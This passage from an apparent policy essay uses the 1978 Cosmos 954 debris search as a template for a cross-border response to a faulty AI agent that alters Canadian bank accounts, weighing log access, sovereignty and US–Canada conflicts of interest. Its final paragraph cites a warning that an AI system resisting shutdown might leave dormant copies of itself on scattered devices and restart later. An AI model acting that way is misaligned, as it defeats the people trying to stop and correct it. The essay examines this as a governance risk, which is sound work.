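The search would suffer more. According to a 1980 newspaper report quoted by Dean and Lackenbauer, the Soviet Union refused to say how many radioactive rods the satellite had contained. The searchers therefore could not tell how many were still missing, and Dan Billing, who had been the Northwest Territories' emergency officer, said that an undetected rod might be "a bit of a landmine". Without the company's logs, the two governments would not know which accounts the agent had opened. They would have to ask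 every bank to search its own records with a poorer program, which would produce more false alarms.

A rival might also withhold the logs to protect its secrets. The Soviet Union risked exposing similar secrets in 1978, and American scientists did learn about Soviet reactor design from the fuel they recovered in Canada.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the European Union's code for AI providers shares many emergency goals with Chinese frameworks, and the code lists loss of control among its main risks. But preparing for the same accident at home does not commit two governments to notify each other when it happens. Gruetzemacher leaves politics out of his framework, but notes that a response abroad requires either coordination or a violation of another country's sovereignty. A government can block an app at home without either, but breaking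 into the company's computers abroad to switch off the agent would plainly violate sovereignty. Canada considered even the satellite's uninvited arrival a breach of its own.

### If the helping government is also home to the operator

In the last variation, the agent is American again but makes its mistake only with Canadian bank numbers, which have a different format from American ones, so all the victims are in Canada. The American government, which supervises, taxes and perhaps buys from the company at fault, is best placed to help them.

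In 1978 three governments had separate roles. The Soviet Union had lost the satellite, Canada had the debris, and the United States came to help. The Americans had no reason to play down what they found. If anything, they wanted to find more, since they could learn something about a Soviet reactor from each piece. Canada could trust their readings partly because both countries wanted to find the debris.

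Here the US government has reasons to want the search to find few altered accounts. A long list could damage an important company, and its owners would rather not see the list in court. The American officials who help Canada search would be gathering evidence for Canadian lawsuits against an American firm. Even honest officials might wait for the company's lawyers to approve each file, or accept the company's view that a doubtful account was sound. Canada would have trouble telling whether they were being careful or protecting the company.

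The search is also more intrusive than the one in 1978. A search of Canadian mailboxes would show American officials whom Canadians pay and for what, whereas a fragment of Cosmos 954 revealed nothing about the people of Snowdrift, though it revealed a good deal about the Soviet Union.

The open-weight version weakens every tool, and the silent operator would be familiar to anyone who worked on the 1978 case. This version differs most from the original because it removes the outsider who could be trusted to help, and neither a treaty nor a better detector would bring that outsider back.

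In exchange, Canada gains an ally with power over the system's operator. Washington could do nothing about a Soviet satellite, but it can order an American company to switch off its model, and in June 2026 it got one withdrawn within hours. American authorities also do not always side with American firms. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the July break-in. OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and the victim was another AI company, so it is weak evidence that Washington would get the logs to Ottawa quickly.

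The 1978 command arrangement, in which American experts worked under Canadian direction, suggests a partial remedy. Canada could insist on its own copy of the logs from the first evening and have Canadian reviewers decide which accounts the agent had harmed. Washington could separate the officials who advise Canada from those who deal with the company. These steps would take time, just as Canada's insistence on using its own aircraft delayed the first flights in 1978. Spending twelve hours copying logs would do little harm once the agent had stopped, but would double the damage if it were still running.

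### The case for using the template, and the case against

The template fits best in the days after the agent has stopped. From Monday night the altered accounts are much like debris. They stay where they are, hidden among a far larger number of harmless ones, and nobody knows how many there are. A broad survey, a closer second look and an inspection by hand would be a good way to find them. The template also shows how a country without enough experts can borrow them and stay in charge.

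Canada relied heavily on American help in 1978. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on their AI governance, includes four tests of their ability to respond to an incident: an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and experience of real incidents. Canada would have met few, if any, of the equivalent tests for satellites in January 1978, and it coped because a prepared neighbour arrived the same day. Most countries with users of American agents are in that position now. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which would make a standing team easier to justify than it was after a crash that some thought would never recur.

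Banks already have fraud departments, which would do most of the review without help from soldiers or diplomats. But each bank sees only its own customers, and the company may not want to give a hundred banks a list of its mistakes. Governments would be useful mainly for getting that list from the company quickly and assuring the banks that it is genuine, which is a much smaller job than Morning Light.

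The best argument against the template is that it starts too late. Nobody could stop Cosmos 954, so the operation doesn't show how to stop a failing agent, and officials who followed it might assemble a search team while the agent was still running. In 1978 nearly four days passed between the crash and the first confirmed find. If the number of altered accounts doubled every 12 hours, 2,000 would become 512,000 in four days.

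Different people can do the two jobs. The company, or a circuit-breaker it installed beforehand, stops the agent, and then the search begins, following the 1978 pattern. The doubling is also an assumption of the example, and a fault that stayed in the accounts where it began would leave more time.

That reply is good enough for an accident but less convincing for an AI system that works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and start again when the emergency measures end. The searchers would then never know whether the agent had stopped for good or would restart after they finished.
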